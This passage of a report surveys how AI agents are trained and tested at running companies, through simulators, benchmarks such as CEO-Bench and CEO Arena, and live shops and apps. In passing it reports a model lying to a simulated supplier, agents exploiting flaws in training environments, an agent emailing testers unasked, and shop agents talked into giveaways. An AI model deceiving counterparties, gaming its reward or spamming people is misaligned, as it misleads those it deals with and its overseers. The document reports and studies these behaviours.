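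In Vending-Bench, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 successfully lied to a simulated supplier about soda prices, but a real wholesaler might have asked to see the invoice.

The methods also combine well. The booking firm could use rules for its accounts, a fitted model for monthly cancellations and language models for negotiations. The rules would set a minimum price, so that no supplier could be persuaded to accept less.

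### How closely simulated customers match real ones

Language models playing customers give plausible answers, but these aren't necessarily accurate. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people's answers with those of "digital twins", language models given detailed information about each person's earlier answers. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

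That lack of variety would be a serious fault in a pricing simulator. The most a real salon will pay might be anywhere between $42 and $90. If simulated salons all refuse to pay more than around $55, an agent will learn to charge $54 and expect to lose almost no customers.

Predicting behaviour step by step is harder still. Also in 2025, Yuxuan Lu and colleagues tested language models on 31,865 real online shopping sessions. Without special training, the models predicted a shopper's next action correctly about 12% of the time. A smaller model trained on real shoppers' clicks reached 17%. The booking firm only needs to know how many salons will leave, not which ones, so low accuracy about individuals could be tolerable if the errors cancelled out. The results for the twins give little reason to expect that, because detailed personal information did not make them much better at predicting group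 averages.

In experiments on simulated customers, George Gui and Olivier Toubia showed in 2023 that when they changed a product's price in the prompt, the language model also changed its assumptions about things the prompt didn't mention. For example, a high price might suggest a luxury product or expensive competitors. The simulated customer then responds to these assumptions as well as to the price. Stating the competitors' prices and the product's usual price should reduce this problem, but nobody can list everything a model might infer.

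The 2026 forecasts that Siddiqui and Perera collected were right about direction but often wrong about size, which also suggests that language models are better suited to writing a customer's complaint than to estimating how many customers complain. A builder could base the number of complaints on real cancellations and have the language model write them.

### Checks before training

The builder can start by testing whether the simulator reproduces a past shock that was left out of its data. The booking firm could fit the model without last spring's outage, then simulate a similar outage and compare the predicted cancellations with the real ones. A simulator that predicts ordinary months well can still fail this test, because ordinary months show little about how angry customers behave. A firm with few shocks in its history could create small ones, such as a $45 price for a hundred randomly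 chosen salons.

Some parameters will remain unknown, so the builder should vary them between episodes. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival in the reminder market will match any price change. The agent does best on average by charging $9, which earns $350 if the rival stays at $10 and $275 if it matches. If the builder instead trains for the worst case, the agent keeps the price at $10, because any change could leave it with less than $300. Varying the rival's behavior makes the agent more cautious, and too much variation could stop it from trying anything. An agent with a memory can do better by learning to cut its price slightly, watch the rival for a month and then choose a price.

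The next check is for ways to score well without running the business well. Pan and colleagues took a competent scripted strategy and replaced one part at a time with neglect or a shortcut. For example, they compared prices that covered all costs with prices close to cost and with extreme markups. In all five areas they report, the sensible version earned between $5,600 and $63,600 more than the better of the two alternatives. They also prevented agents from reading the simulator's code or hidden data.

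These tests cover only the shortcuts the designers thought of, and an agent will try many others during training. A builder should also train an agent for a while, read the records of its highest-scoring attempts and fix any flaws it exploited. For a newsletter article published by the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain asked 18 people from AI developers and environment suppliers what makes a good training environment. The most consistent answer was resistance to this kind of cheating, which one founder said takes "many many iterations" to achieve. In coding tasks, for instance, models had found the solution by looking at later versions of the same program.

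The interviewees also wanted tasks of varied difficulty. Several asked for a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. At 2%, a group of 16 attempts has only a 28% chance of containing a success, while a group of 128 has a 92% chance. If survival were the only reward, an agent running a simulated company would likewise learn nothing if it went bankrupt in every early attempt. The builder could start the company with more cash or weaker rivals, then make the market harsher as the agent improves.

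Good training environments are expensive. The interviewees said a typical task costs $200 to $2,000. Barber and Denain cite a figure of about $20,000 for a basic copy of a website, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. One researcher complained that many cheap copies are too buggy to be useful. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more money than it saves.

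Finally, the builder should keep some markets out of training. If the agent practises on salons in five cities, testing it in a sixth can show whether it has learned to run a booking firm or only memorised those five. The test is weaker if the same programmer wrote all six with the same rules, since they will share mistakes. A simulator written by someone else would be a harder test, and a small trial in a real market would be even harder.

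### What training in business simulators has achieved

Amazon's and Alibaba's agents improved real businesses after training in simulators, but each did one narrow job with plenty of data. Published results for language-model agents that run a broader business are more modest.

Bansal and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to buy stock for their simulated wholesaler over 90-day quarters. The job is difficult because mistakes, such as short deliveries to restaurants, lead to lost orders only weeks later. Rewarding the model for how well it restocked individual products improved its daily scores but worsened its results over the full quarter.

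The researchers had more success starting Qwen partway through quarters that other models had run. They restored the exact state of the business on a given morning and had Qwen continue from there, so it could practise recovering from trouble without copying the earlier model's next actions. They trained Qwen on four simulated businesses, used a fifth to make adjustments, and kept a sixth for a single final test.

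On the sixth business, training made the model more consistent. The model could promise to cover a customer's missing goods with emergency purchases, and after training it broke about one of these promises per quarter, down from nearly six. The share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could be anywhere from a small loss to a gain of about $3,700. The trained model still lost an average of $4,495 per quarter. It hadn't learned to order enough stock in advance, so keeping its promises meant buying the missing goods at about two and a half times the usual price.

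This result shows some transfer to an unfamiliar business, but that business ran on the same simulator. *AgentMercury* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026) tested transfer to tasks that other people had designed. Jeong and Yoon generated 4,783 imitation companies, each with its own software and records, and trained models by reinforcement learning on 43,300 office tasks. A program checked the final state of each company's database. On a separate test of business software tasks, a small model's score rose from 12.3 to 15.7 and a larger one's from 24.8 to 28.1. The small model's score on a mathematics competition also rose, from 45.9 to 56.0, but its score on the customer-service part of the business test fell from 9.2 to 5.6.

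This broad improvement suggests that the models learned general habits, such as working through a long task without losing track. The small model also ran out of space less often as training went on, which may explain part of its gain. Such general habits would help an agent run a company, but the imitation companies had no customers who could leave or rivals who could cut prices, so the models got no practice at predicting either.

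## How current agents perform in simulated companies

Researchers have mostly put language models in charge of simulated companies without first training them there. As far as anyone outside the AI developers knows, the developers hadn't trained them in these simulators either. The scores measure how well a model runs a business with its existing general skills and whatever it learns during a single run.

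In an early experiment, published in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o run a simulated car company. They compared it with 344 people, including students and bank executives, who played the same game. GPT-4o beat the best of them on most measures of business performance, but the game's virtual board fired it sooner because it coped badly with shocks such as the collapse in demand during the pandemic. Models have far more to do in newer tests, but the two largest tests compare them with simple programs rather than with people.

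### Five hundred days at a software company

The company in CEO-Bench starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent can use its 34 tools any number of times in each simulated week, and its score is the company's cash on day 500. If cash falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy. Customers' preferences are hidden, and the agent has to pay for research to discover some of the 26 customer groups.

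Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy, and only three models ever finished with more money than they started with. The table shows selected results, along with those of a rule-based baseline that follows a fixed operating procedure and uses no language model.

| Company run by | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | $15.8 million | – |
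| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $44,000 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | Bankrupt by day 59 | 3 of 3 |

Problems often took a long time to appear. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million at one point and lost nearly all of it. Fable 5's failed run lasted until day 385, so a one-year test would have missed the failure.

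These figures come from the July 2026 revision. Press reports in June used an earlier version with much higher scores. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* gave $47.15 million for Fable 5 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5, both well above the baseline. The baseline's score is the same in both versions, which suggests that the change was in the models' runs rather than the market. The July results don't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. An unrelated test called CEO Bench, which Weichsel (2026) announced for the company Turing, scores agents on 40 financial and operational tasks in a fictional sleep-products company.

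Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could earn at most about $2.2 billion in their simulator, 174 times Fable 5's best result. They added up the revenue from winning every customer group at the highest price it would pay, subtracted the costs, and multiplied the result by 0.49 to allow for delays and lost deals. But their plan starts every research project on day 1, which would cost $9.2 million, and the company has only $1 million. The models clearly have room to improve, but nobody has shown that a plan could earn anything close to $2.2 billion.

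### The recipe that beat every model

The baseline charges fixed prices of $12, $25 and $55 a month for its three plans. It targets a single group of customers and spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for them. From day 20 it also spends $750 a day on advertising to them. It adjusts support spending to the number of customers and buys enough computing capacity to keep usage at about 80% of the limit. It does no market research and never negotiates with large customers. If nobody subscribed, this spending would reduce the company's cash to its $100,000 safety limit in about four months. The most cautious models cut spending to protect their cash but still ended up with very little.

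The comparison favors the recipe. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it in the same market the models faced and reported the best. If scores were pure luck, the best of 24 attempts would typically be about 1.95 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for the best of three. The recipe also uses the simulator's table of which advertising channel works best for each group, while the models had to work this out from their sales records.

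Still, trying 24 recipes and keeping the best is a crude form of training, and the winning recipe beat models that wrote their own forecasting software. None of those models could start again after a failed run and use what it had learned. Anyone building an agent for the booking firm should try a similar search before a more elaborate method, then test the winning recipe in markets that weren't part of the search.

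### Finishing with no customers

GPT-5.6 Sol ended its best run with $11.3 million and no customers. It grew faster than the other leading models early on, but then lost customers and had none by day 420. Opus 4.8 lost all its customers around the middle of its best run. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week.

The score may be the cause, because customers who remain at the end add nothing to it. Customers seem to be worth little in the last month. Fable 5's best run had about 7,000 of them on day 469, but its cash rose by only $43,000 from then to the end.

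Customers pay every 30 days, so those who stayed after day 420 would have paid Sol two or three more times. Under this score, losing that money makes sense only if keeping the customers would have cost more. It might have, because competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect, and a company that stops improving its product will lose them. At the baseline's rate of $6,000 a day, improving the product for the remaining 80 days would have cost $480,000. If Sol's remaining customers would have paid less than that, letting them go was the right decision under this score, though perhaps not for an owner who wanted the business to continue after day 500.

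Chen and colleagues report that Opus 4.8 became passive after building up a cash reserve, and moved from growth to collecting what it could from existing customers. On day 231, it wrote a program to count that week's renewals. About 16,000 customers were due to pay, and about 85% of them cancelled. With 269 days left, each could have paid eight or nine more times. Opus 4.8 finished with about a fifth of Fable 5's cash, so the score is a poor explanation for this change, which was probably just a bad strategy.

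To test the score's influence, researchers could restart Sol's run from day 300, tell the model that the company will operate until day 1,000, and see whether it keeps its customers. Chen and colleagues varied the length of the run, the competitor and the agents' software, but not what the score counts.

### Shorter runs, weaker competitors and different software

When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested finished with less than $1 million. They conclude that most models are weak even at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal. They may be right, but a company can also lose money early on because it is spending to earn more later. In its best 500-day run, Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 in cash by day 30 but made $12.6 million in the end. In a 50-day run, the best plan might be to spend almost nothing. In the earlier version of the simulation,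 though, GPT-5.5 made a profit in 50 days, according to The Decoder.

The competitor makes the task much harder. It copies between 20% and 50% of the company's accumulated improvements to the product, which raises every customer's expectations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally did better against weaker versions of it, and much better with no competitor.

Improvements for one group of customers are harder to copy. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on them, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20. The baseline spent 97%, which could explain much of its success. Unlike the models, which had to discover a good strategy, the baseline had one built in.

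The software around a model also affected its score. Chen and colleagues mostly used a minimal program that let the agent run commands and edit files. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Sol did worse in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Both took fewer turns per simulated day in these tools, possibly because the tools' built-in instructions are meant for software engineering. A company that tests a model in one program and uses it in another could therefore get quite different results.

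Chen and colleagues also looked for abilities that correlated with success. Compared with three weaker models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put more of their advertising money into the best channels, forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead more accurately, and wrote more contingency plans. These abilities may plausibly explain the better results, but the evidence is thin. The three weaker models ranked last, so almost anything that better models do more often would correlate with success. The study also measured contingency planning only by how often a model used the word "if" in its notes.

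### Remembering a bad client

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents keep useful notes. Each agent had $200,000, a fixed staff and one simulated year to make money by choosing contracts and assigning employees to them. About a third of the clients were secretly dishonest. After the agent accepted a job from one of them, the work grew until the deadline was almost impossible to meet. Missing a deadline cost 35% of the advertised fee. Dishonest clients offered competitive fees, so the agent could identify them only by noticing whose jobs kept failing.

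The agent could see only its last 20 turns and a page of its own notes. If it didn't write down that a client had cheated it, it would soon lose that information. In two-thirds of the runs, the notes never listed any clients to avoid. Half the models accepted dishonest clients' jobs more often than they would have by choosing at random. These clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies.

Seven of the 12 models lost money on average over three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, ending with an average of $1.27 million. GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, ended with $1.21 million at about an eleventh of the computing cost. The best predictor of success was how much a model used its notes.

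CEO-Bench and *CEO Arena* also clear the agent's conversation history every simulated week and leave it with only its files. In all three tests, an agent can learn from experience only by writing things down. Reinforcement learning could plausibly improve its note-taking, because a note about a bad client helps the agent later in the same run.

### Eight companies in one market

*CEO Arena*, from September 2026, has eight agent-run companies compete for the same customers over 500 days. Each starts with $500,000 in cash, plus stock with a resale value of $16,000. Every week the agents set prices, stock levels, advertising and other spending. A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus the $516,000 it started with.

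The researchers tested eight language models and one rule-based firm. Each market left out one of these nine candidates, and each of the nine possible line-ups ran with three seeds, so every candidate has 24 results from the 27 main runs. Only three candidates made money on average. Of the 216 results, 145 were losses and 16 were bankruptcies.

To measure what an agent does to everyone else, the researchers replace it with the rule-based firm and run the market again, with the same seed and the same seven rivals. For an agent *B*, the effect on the whole market is

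Δ_market = [*S*_B − *S*_R] + Σ_A [*S*_A(with *B*) − *S*_A(with the rule)]

Here *S*_B is the agent's score, *S*_R is the rule-based firm's score in the same position, and *S*_A is the score of a rival *A*. The first bracket is the agent's gain over the rule-based firm. The sum is the total change in the seven rivals' scores, including the effects of anything they did in response.

| Company run by | Average score | Own gain over the rule | Effect on seven rivals | Effect on the market |
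|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $117,000 | $116,000 | $350,000 | $467,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,000 | $132,000 | −$221,000 | −$90,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,000 | $23,000 | $134,000 | $157,000 |
| Rule-based firm | −$47,000 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | −$55,000 | −$518,000 | −$573,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | −$327,000 | −$131,000 | −$458,000 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | −$460,000 | −$180,000 | −$640,000 |

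Sol gained $132,000 over the rule, but its rivals together lost $221,000. Sol spent more than twice as much on advertising as Astra and sold 28% more goods, yet earned less. Astra's notes show that it repeatedly cut stock and unused capacity to match its sales.

Astra's rivals did better because their spending fell by more than their revenue. Compared with the markets where the rule-based firm took Astra's place, their combined revenue was $437,000 lower, but they spent $793,000 less. Most companies in these markets lost money, so spending less was often an improvement. Sol's rivals lost $1.07 million in revenue and cut spending by only $882,000.

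Astra's effect on the market was positive with all three seeds. Sol's was negative with two and positive with one, so its average could easily be due to chance. The market total also leaves out gains and losses to customers. If Sol won sales with lower prices or better products, some of what its rivals lost may have gone to its customers. That would be ordinary competition, and the owners of Sol's company would have little reason to object.

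*CEO Arena* also looks for lasting effects between particular pairs, such as Sol's apparent harm to Sonnet 5. With five comparisons per pair, the average effect was larger than its standard deviation in four of 56 pairs. Chance alone would produce about five such pairs if there were no real effects and the comparisons were independent. The researchers describe this threshold as a way to choose which pairs to display, not as a significance test.

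### A good recipe with the wrong rivals

The rule-based firm in *CEO Arena* had a fairer selection process than the one in CEO-Bench. The researchers tried 24 versions on three seeds, then checked the best one on three other seeds. It earned an average of $79,000 in that check but lost an average of $47,000 in the main runs.

The recipe passed a careful test during the search but lost money in the main runs, probably because its rivals were different. During the search, it competed against eight other rule-based firms, all with fixed prices and modest spending. In the main runs, it faced language models that cut prices, advertised and developed new products. The simulator was otherwise the same. The main markets had eight companies instead of nine, which left 12.5% more potential customers per company, so a shortage of customers doesn't explain the loss.

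The language models' worst results came from much simpler mistakes. In one run, Doubao raised its stock targets for two products to 10,000 units each. The next day it spent $469,000 on goods, which left it with $57, and it went bankrupt four days later. In another, DeepSeek V4 Pro had about $339,000 when it set daily budgets of $75,000 for development and $63,450 for advertising. It went bankrupt within three days, before it could make another decision. The tools take amounts in cents, so the model may have mixed up the units. The simulator accepted all of these as valid commands. A daily spending limit in the payment system would have stopped the spending in both runs.

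Agents in *CEO Arena* also had a reason to change their behaviour near the end, because unsold stock is worth only about 31% of what it cost. In one run, Astra stopped reordering on day 490 and sold its remaining stock. Over the last ten days it took in $39,775 and spent $5,840. The way runs are scored explains this decision far better than it explains customer losses in the middle of a CEO-Bench run.

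### How far to trust the rankings

Three runs are too few to estimate reliably how often a model fails. Fable 5 went bankrupt in one of its three CEO-Bench runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate of about 1% to 91%. All three runs used the same seed, so they don't show how Fable 5 would do in a different market.

Ranking models by their best run makes this worse, because it rewards gambling. Suppose one strategy always earns $5 million, while a gamble earns $12 million a third of the time and otherwise ends in bankruptcy. The gamble earns $4 million on average, but the best of three attempts will be $12 million about 70% of the time. Sol's best run puts it close behind Fable 5, but its average over three runs was about $3.8 million. An owner with one company should care more about the average and the chance of ruin than about the best run. *CEO Arena* ranks candidates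 more soundly, because it averages 24 results for each. Even so, when the researchers repeated all nine line-ups twice with one of the seeds, Qwen's average changed from a loss to a profit and back to a loss.

Rankings also differ between simulators. He et al. note that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Gemini 3 Flash in YC-Bench but better in Vending-Bench. Sonnet 4.6 also did better in CEO-Bench, where it survived two of its three runs and Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt in all of its runs. Of the three models tested in both CEO-Bench and *CEO Arena*, Sol came first in both, but Sonnet 5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro in CEO-Bench and lost to it in *CEO Arena*. Some of these reversals may be due to luck, since there were few runs. But if a model's rank depends on the simulator, its rank in any one simulator is weak evidence of how well it would run a real company.

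Real companies also involve work that these simulators leave out. CEO-Bench reduces the product to a quality score, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to judge a model's ideas for changing it. CEO-Bench also has no fundraising, security or legal compliance, and *CEO Arena* has no borrowing, labour market or regulation. An agent could top both rankings without hiring anyone or thinking of a new product. *CEO Arena* says that its results haven't been tested against real firms. To test whether they carry over, someone would have to run several models in both a simulator and similar real businesses, and check whether the same ones did well.

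## Training in real firms, or relying on skills learned elsewhere

A builder who doesn't trust any simulator can let the agent practise in a real firm with real customers, or train it on other kinds of work and hope that its skills carry over to running a company. Most live experiments so far combine the two by putting a model trained on other work in charge of a real shop or app.

### What one firm can test on its own

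Live practice works well when a firm makes the same kind of decision thousands of times and soon sees the results. The booking firm could show one advertisement to half its website's visitors and another to the rest. Each visitor is then a one-step episode, so credit assignment is easy. The agent can also show the better advertisement to more visitors as evidence comes in.

The number of visitors, salons or firms needed in each of two groups is about

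*n* = 16σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the results and δ is the difference the test should detect. With *n* in each group, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/*n*). A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives 15.7σ²/δ², which statisticians round up to 16.

| Difference to detect | Needed in each group |
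|---|---|
| 4% or 5% of visitors sign up | 6,900 visitors |
| 2% or 5% of salons cancel in a month | 600 salons |
| 2% or 3% of salons cancel in a month | 3,900 salons |
| 2% or 2.2% of salons cancel in a month | 82,000 salons |

If the website gets 1,000 visitors a day, the first test takes two weeks. The firm has 2,000 salons, so it could charge half of them $50 and find out within a month whether cancellations had risen to 5%. A rise to 3% would take about four months to detect, and a rise to 2.2% almost seven years. The price test also relies on salons paying $50 not hearing that others pay $40.

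A company has nothing to split into comparison groups when it merges, reorganises, replaces its head of sales or enters a new country, so learning from trials of these decisions requires comparing whole firms.

### More than a thousand firms for one lesson

Suppose a new management policy raises a firm's annual growth by 5 percentage points, and growth varies between firms with a standard deviation of 30 points. The formula gives 16 × 30²/5² = 576 firms in each group, or 1,152 in total. They would have to follow their assigned policies for a year to produce one comparison between two policies.

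Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer firms, only 36 per group for a policy that adds 20 points. A longer trial also reduces the number of firms needed, if the effect lasts and random variation is independent from year to year. A five-year trial could detect the 5-point effect with 115 firms per group, but the agent would not get the result until the trial ended.

In 2013 the economist Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues published the results of a trial of this kind at 17 textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the trial. They then spent four more months at 14 randomly chosen plants introducing standard practices, such as recording defects, tracking stock and maintaining machines on a schedule. Six other plants got only the diagnosis. Productivity at the 14 plants rose by 17% in the first year, and the researchers estimated that annual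 profit rose by about $300,000 per plant. The project cost about $1.3 million.

A trial this small could succeed because the plants all made similar cloth and the researchers collected weekly figures from each one. By the same arithmetic as before, comparing 14 plants with 6 can reliably detect a 17-point effect only if the plants otherwise differ by no more than about 12 points. The researchers also measured output, defects and stock, which respond faster than a company's growth or market value.

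As training data, though, the experiment provides only one comparison, between a bundle of 38 practices and no bundle, so it can't show which practices mattered most. Training an agent on even a thousand such comparisons would cost $1.3 billion and require a great many factory owners to agree to take part.

### A developer with a hundred thousand customers

An AI developer whose agent runs many firms could detect smaller effects than a single owner could. If 100,000 firms used the same agent, the developer could randomly assign half of them a slightly different version and detect an effect of about half a percentage point on annual growth. It could also run many trials at once by randomly assigning each firm a version of the pricing policy and, independently, a version of the hiring policy, as long as the policies don't interact strongly.

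This is probably the best hope for learning slow decisions from experience, but it has serious problems. Each lesson still takes a year or more, and the market may have changed by then. Many of the firms would compete with each other, so a policy that wins customers from firms in the other group would look better in the trial than it would if every firm adopted it. The owners would also have to let the developer experiment on their companies, and few would agree to have a decision such as whether to merge made at random.

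### Skyfall buys three businesses

In July 2026 the startup Skyfall AI announced a plan to buy a small online business for up to $1 million, put an AI in charge and double the business's revenue within six months. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), people would handle only legal and regulatory tasks, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up banking and filing taxes.

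Skyfall had started with a theme-park game. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) quotes co-founder Sam Pasupalak as saying the AI's success in the game gave the company confidence. Skyfall's published results are much less encouraging. *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)*, by Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), describes a simulator in which a manager takes one action each morning, such as building a ride or hiring a mechanic, and tries to maximize the park's value. Expert human players did 11.4 times as well as the AI agents in the easy version, which lasts 50 days, and 15.3 times as well in the medium version, which lasts 100 days and requires players to research new attractions before building them.

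Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also tested whether models could learn from practice. Before the scored game, a model got 100 days in a sandbox where it could give itself money, unlock research, undo actions, and write notes to read later. The models still failed to learn how the park worked. The tests used models from 2025, and Skyfall may well have built something better since.

By 9 November 2026 Skyfall AI had bought three businesses and was running them with Steve, a network of AI agents. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that monthly revenue had risen by 127.7% at one business and was 3% below its level when Skyfall AI bought it at another. The third was too new to judge. Skyfall AI counts the second as a success too, because its revenue had been falling for five years and has now stabilised.

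The first business has already passed its revenue target, the best result anyone has reported for an AI running a real firm, but this is weak evidence that Steve manages well. Steve could have raised revenue by overspending on advertising, and a small business can double its revenue by winning a handful of customers. Skyfall measured the growth over a quarter, but Steve had run the business for only "over two months", so part of the rise may have come before Steve took over. There is also no comparison group to show what a competent human buyer would have achieved.

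People also have a larger role than the July plan suggested. A human owner sets Steve's goals and approves the most important decisions. A program checks each action against the owner's rules before it runs, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, requires approval, or blocks it. In Skyfall AI's example, Steve could refund up to $30 on its own but would need approval for more. This is a sensible way to limit an agent's authority, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the growth came from the agent and how much from the owner.

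### How Steve learns on the job

An agent doesn't necessarily learn from running a firm, but Skyfall designed Steve to learn from its results. Steve keeps a model of the business, written as a program, that relates customers, product use, revenue and costs. Its proposals can include a forecast, a date and a level of confidence. Steve later compares the forecast with the result and revises its model, instructions or code.

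Skyfall AI gives two examples of what Steve has learned. Steve tried several versions of its customer emails and rewrote its instructions to use the ones that worked best. It also fixed a problem in which a growth agent and an engineering agent kept passing the same website update back and forth, partly because one of them lacked the access to make the change. A coordinating agent now settles such disputes.

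Both lessons had quick, clear feedback. An email gets a response within days, and a stuck update is obvious. Learning whether the business should have a different product would take much longer, and three companies are too few to separate a good product decision from luck. Skyfall plans to spend $2 million on five more startups, which would give it eight firms, all run by Steve. Detecting even the 20-point effect would require 72 firms, half of them run some other way.

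### One day with an app

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a single 24-hour run in which GPT-5.6 Sol controlled a computer, a bank account and GutCheck, a simple iPhone app. The model was told to grow the business as much as possible, immediately. The app went from 61 to 66 users and earned no new revenue.

According to the headline, the agent lost $447, but its money fell by only $99.50, from $350.00 to $250.50. That is exactly the price of a campaign it set up to pay 50 testers to try the app, with an incentive for them to buy it. The remaining $347.50 doesn't appear in the balances. It could be the cost of computing, since the run used 320.7 million prompt tokens, which would cost that much at about $1.08 per million.

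The agent improved some of the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for ways to advertise. Bot detectors and login errors blocked many of its attempts. As the deadline approached, it sent a lot of unwanted email to people who had tested the app. A memory leak in the web browser, which the agent apparently didn't notice, crashed the computer and stopped the agent's work for three hours.

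It also changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, and finally made the app free. With about 60 users and roughly two hours per price, neither the agent nor a person could have learned which price was best. Training on the number of users would also have rewarded the agent for paid testers, so the reward problem arises with real money too.

### Three days with fifteen businesses

Andon Labs began a larger test on 30 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 per business and no human help. Faisal reports that over 77 hours they made 12 sales totaling $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting computing costs.

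| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Most new businesses lose money in their first three days, so these losses don't show that the models are bad managers. Fable's sales are more informative. It sold permit reports to builders and funeral programmes to families. About 1.7% of people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with a typical rate of about 4% for businesses run by people.

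Three days was too short for Fable to learn how to close that gap. Eleven sales at a rate of 1.7% means about 650 clicks, or 130 per business. To detect a change that doubled the rate to 3.4%, a business would need about 1,400 clicks on each version of its page, which would take ten weeks at the rate Fable was getting clicks. So even a web advertisement, the classic example of a fast trial, can be slow to test when a business is small.

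### Shops that forget their own rules

Andon Labs' physical shops have run for longer. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini, with human baristas. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. But Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that by mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Part of that was the normal cost of opening, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu. An Andon Labs employee blamed Mona's limited context, because the agent forgot old orders once they dropped out of it.

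*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that seven months after opening, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and the agent's computing often cost as much as the day's revenue or more. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000 at the café before GPT replaced it, so it isn't clear how much any one model contributed to the poor results.

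A better manager would also learn slowly there. Suppose a new menu raised sales from 10 a day to 12. Even if sales varied only by chance, detecting the improvement would take about 44 days with each menu. Weather, weekends and holidays would make it take longer.

Luna, the AI agent at Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, runs on Anthropic's Claude. In August 2026 it recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote and needed a reminder. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises the account of a reporter who visited a month later and found no customers and a shop that was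 losing money fast.

The same weakness appeared in the first of these experiments, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop in mid-2025, according to IntuitionLabs. Anthropic reports that employees talked Claude into giving them discounts. After someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, Claude announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. A later vending machine business went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded the AI running it to give away all the stock.

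These shops tested finished models and didn't train them, and nobody can reset a real shop to let an agent try the same day again. ZenML reports that Andon Labs now copies real businesses into simulations that it calls "digital clones", so that it can repeat a test from the same state. However, the customers in these copies are simulated.

### A job with too little data

If practice in real firms is so slow, an AI agent may have to learn the skills elsewhere. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two ways an AI system can become good at a task. In the task-based approach, developers train it on that task, as DeepMind did with Go. In the generalisation-based approach, the system learns from other tasks and can then do new ones with little or no extra training. Ngo's example was GPT-3, which learned to predict text and could then do many other things. He regarded the two approaches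 as ends of a spectrum.

Ngo gave the chief executive's job as an example of one that would be hard to automate with the task-based approach. Setting strategy, hiring and writing speeches all depend on the industry, the company's culture, its rivals and its government, and on how these will change over decades. He thought it virtually impossible to simulate all this well enough to produce large amounts of training data, and there are too few real chief executives to learn from. He accepted that an enormous effort might succeed anyway, but expected that general systems would be able to do the job first.

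Ngo thought it very likely that AI would eventually learn to run companies, and his argument about how it will do so draws on human evolution. He pointed out that evolution never trained anyone to be a chief executive. People acquired general skills in a very different environment, and some now run companies well with little further training.

That comparison makes the job sound easier than it is. Most chief executives have spent decades working in companies, and boards choose them from many candidates. The Indian experiment also shows that experienced managers can overlook large, ordinary improvements. But it supports Ngo in another way, because the consultants brought practices that factories elsewhere had used for decades, and these worked in plants the consultants had never run. A language model has read about the same practices, so it may offer much of that benefit without learning from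 new trials. Getting a factory to adopt them took the consultants months of work on site, and that skill is harder to learn from books.

### Amazon was Bezos's first company

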